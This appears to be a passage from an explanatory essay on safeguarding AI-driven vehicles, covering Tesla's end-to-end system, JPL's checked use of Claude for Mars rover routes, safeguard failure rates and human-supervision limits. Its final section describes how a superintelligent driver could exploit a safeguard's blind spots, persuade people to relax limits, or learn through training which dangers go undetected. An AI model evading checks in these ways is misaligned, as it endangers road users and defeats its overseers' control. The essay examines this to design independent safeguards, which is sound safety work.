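Tesla has gone furthest towards a single network. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) reports that in 2024 Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with one network that runs from the cameras to the controls. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the work, argues that a car constantly makes small value judgements, such as whether to drive through a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. He says engineers struggle to write these down, but a network can learn them from human drivers (Teslarati, *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*). This is a good argument for using a network to choose manoeuvres, but it doesn't rule out checking them with something simpler.

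In cars that Tesla sells to the public, the main safeguard is the person in the driver's seat. Tesla reports that cars with the system engaged travel about 5.1 million miles per major collision off motorways, against 0.7 million for the average American driver. This makes the system look seven times safer, but Nebot and Berrio Perez point out that the average includes many old cars without modern safety features. Compared with Teslas that people drive themselves with those features on, the advantage falls to 1.7 times. Even that figure measures the software and the person supervising it together, and people may choose to use the system on easier roads.

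Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals for a supervisor to use. It entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, and the US road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla certified that the car meets federal equipment standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Tesla still hopes to sell the car to the public by the end of the year, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026).

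### A general-purpose model plans a drive on Mars

In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had Anthropic's Claude plan two drives for the Perseverance rover. Radio signals take about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer the rover in real time. Human planners normally study images, mark a series of waypoints and send the whole route at once. A bad route can end a mission. In 2009, an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into sand and never got out.

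Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of rover driving. Claude then examined images from orbit, joined ten-metre segments into a path, and criticised and revised its plan. It wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

The engineers ran those commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route and made small changes. At one narrow passage, ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on each side more clearly than the orbital images did, so the engineers divided the route more finely there. On Mars, the rover's older navigation software could still steer around obstacles between waypoints.

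Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The second drive took two and a half hours, averaging about 100 metres per hour. JPL's engineers estimate that Claude could halve the time they spend planning routes.

Two successful drives are weak evidence of how often Claude would make a serious mistake, but the arrangement is a good example of checked advice. The engineers had a simulator, information that Claude lacked and enough time to use both. A car at 50 km/h covers those 456 metres in 33 seconds, and another road user can make the plan obsolete at any moment. Similar checking would work much better for a superintelligent system that chose a bus company's routes overnight than for one that steered the buses.

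### What the safeguard can miss

A safeguard covers only dangers that its designers can describe and its sensors can detect. The braking program above stops for a lorry in the lane. It does nothing about a child on the kerb, a bridge that has collapsed beyond the next bend or a cyclist whom the sensors have missed. Suppose a driver proposes *r* dangerous actions per million miles, the safeguard catches a share *c* of them, and the safeguard itself causes *f* crashes. The remaining crash rate is

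*r*(1 − *c*) + *f*

If *r* is 10, *c* is 90% and *f* is 0.2, there are 1.2 crashes per million miles. Making the driver ten times better reduces the rate to 0.3 if the safeguard still catches 90%. But a better driver may make fewer of the simple mistakes that the safeguard catches, leaving mainly the strange ones that it misses.

The term *f* can be large. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after an automatic function meant to improve their handling repeatedly pushed the nose down. In each crash, the function was responding to a single faulty sensor that showed the nose too high, and it had enough power to cause a disaster.

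Braking also isn't always safe. A car that stops on a level crossing, in a burning tunnel or in the fast lane of a motorway faces a new danger. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian did so while pulling over. A safeguard for such situations has to choose where to stop and how to get there, which requires much of the skill of driving.

#### When a safeguard intervenes too often

Suppose a safeguard makes ten checks a second and wrongly rejects one harmless command in 100,000. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the car brakes hard for no reason about every 83 miles, or 12,000 times per million miles. If the driver proposes 10 dangerous actions in those million miles, fewer than one intervention in a thousand is necessary. The others annoy passengers and may cause the car behind to crash.

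Engineers can make the safeguard less sensitive, but it will then miss more real dangers. A stricter safeguard wastes more of the driver's skill. For example, a superintelligent driver might see from a pedestrian's reflection in a shop window that it could pass safely at 30 km/h, but a safeguard that guaranteed the car could stop however the pedestrian moved would still hold it to walking pace.

The same conflict affects where the car can go. The Boeing 777's backup has to fly the aircraft, because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. The closest equivalent for a car would be specialised driving software such as Waymo's. But if that software always has to be able to take over, the superintelligent system can only drive where the specialised software could, which would remove the best argument for using it.

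The restriction may be less severe in practice, because getting to a safe stop is easier than finishing a journey. A simple program might be able to pull over on a snowy mountain road that it couldn't drive for an hour. Such a program would help least when stopping is dangerous, as it is for the family escaping a wildfire.

### When the safeguard is a person

Human supervision often disappoints, although it seems to avoid many of these problems because people understand burning tunnels and children on kerbs. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why, mainly for factories and other industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate. The operator has to watch a process in which almost nothing happens, which people do badly after about half an hour. When something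 does go wrong, it is likely to be unusual, and the operator has to deal with it while out of practice.

A human supervisor can become less reliable as the system improves. Suppose one version of a car makes 10 dangerous mistakes per 100,000 miles and an alert supervisor catches 95% of them, leaving 0.5 crashes per 100,000 miles. The next version makes only one such mistake over the same distance. Its supervisor, who drives 12,000 miles a year, now sees a mistake about every eight years and stops expecting one. If this supervisor catches only half of the mistakes, the crash rate is the same as before.

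A human driver may also take over too late. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to resume control, and longer if they had been holding a phone or another device. The car in the braking example travels about 40 metres in that time, but it has to start its response with 22 metres left. Some drivers take much longer than average. In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), drivers who were asked to take over without any urgency needed between 2 and 26 seconds.

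Even a person who is watching the road may fail to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to avoid an obstacle, and 21 of them crashed while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. Reminders to pay attention did not solve the problem.

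Skill can also decline. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. The doctors found a growth in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes might explain part of the fall, but Bainbridge's argument would lead us to expect one.

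Supervision on public roads has the same weakness. In 2018, the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian had been looking at a phone. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reports that a Tesla more recently crossed the median of an American highway and killed a man. Tesla's data showed that its driver-assistance system was engaged. That alone doesn't establish what caused the crash, but the driver who was supposed to be supervising did not prevent it. Nebot and Berrio Perez therefore argue that a safety case for such cars has to cover the person, the display and the attention monitoring as well as the software.

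A superintelligent driver would make supervision harder still. If it swerved for no visible reason, the supervisor couldn't tell whether it had made a mistake or noticed something that people can't see. Bainbridge anticipated this problem, arguing that if a computer makes decisions because it makes them better than people do, a person has no good way to tell which ones to reject. The supervisor would therefore undo good decisions if they intervened often, and let bad ones through if they learned to trust the system.

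People are more useful as a safeguard when they have time and a separate source of information, as JPL's engineers did. In driving, people can set the speed limit before a journey, review the commands that the simpler safeguard rejected last week, or decide whether a stranded car should enter a closed street.

### Would a superintelligent system respect the limit?

Some limits work even if the driving system doesn't cooperate. A motor that can't push the car past 30 km/h limits its speed whatever the system commands, while an instruction not to exceed 30 km/h works only if the system follows it. The braking safeguard is also independent of the driving system as long as it runs on its own computer, uses its own sensors and accepts no changes from that system.

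A hostile system could deliberately choose actions from the 10% that the safeguard misses, and the safeguard might then give almost no protection. The formula for the remaining crash rate doesn't account for this, because it treats *c* as a fixed share, which is reasonable for accidental mistakes. The system might also persuade people to relax the limits, perhaps by truthfully pointing out how many of the interventions were unnecessary.

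The system could learn to get round the limits even if it has no hostile aim. If developers train it to cause fewer interventions, it may learn to drive more safely, but it may also learn which dangers the safeguard can't detect. The number of interventions falls in both cases. Developers could reduce this problem by keeping some checks out of training and using them only to compare the car's behaviour with what the safeguard recorded.

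A more capable safeguard, such as the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose, would leave fewer gaps but be harder to verify, so engineers would face some of the original problem again. They could use both, with the capable safeguard looking for subtle dangers and the simple one enforcing a few firm limits. The simple one should then have final control of the brakes, because engineers can check it without trusting either of the other systems.
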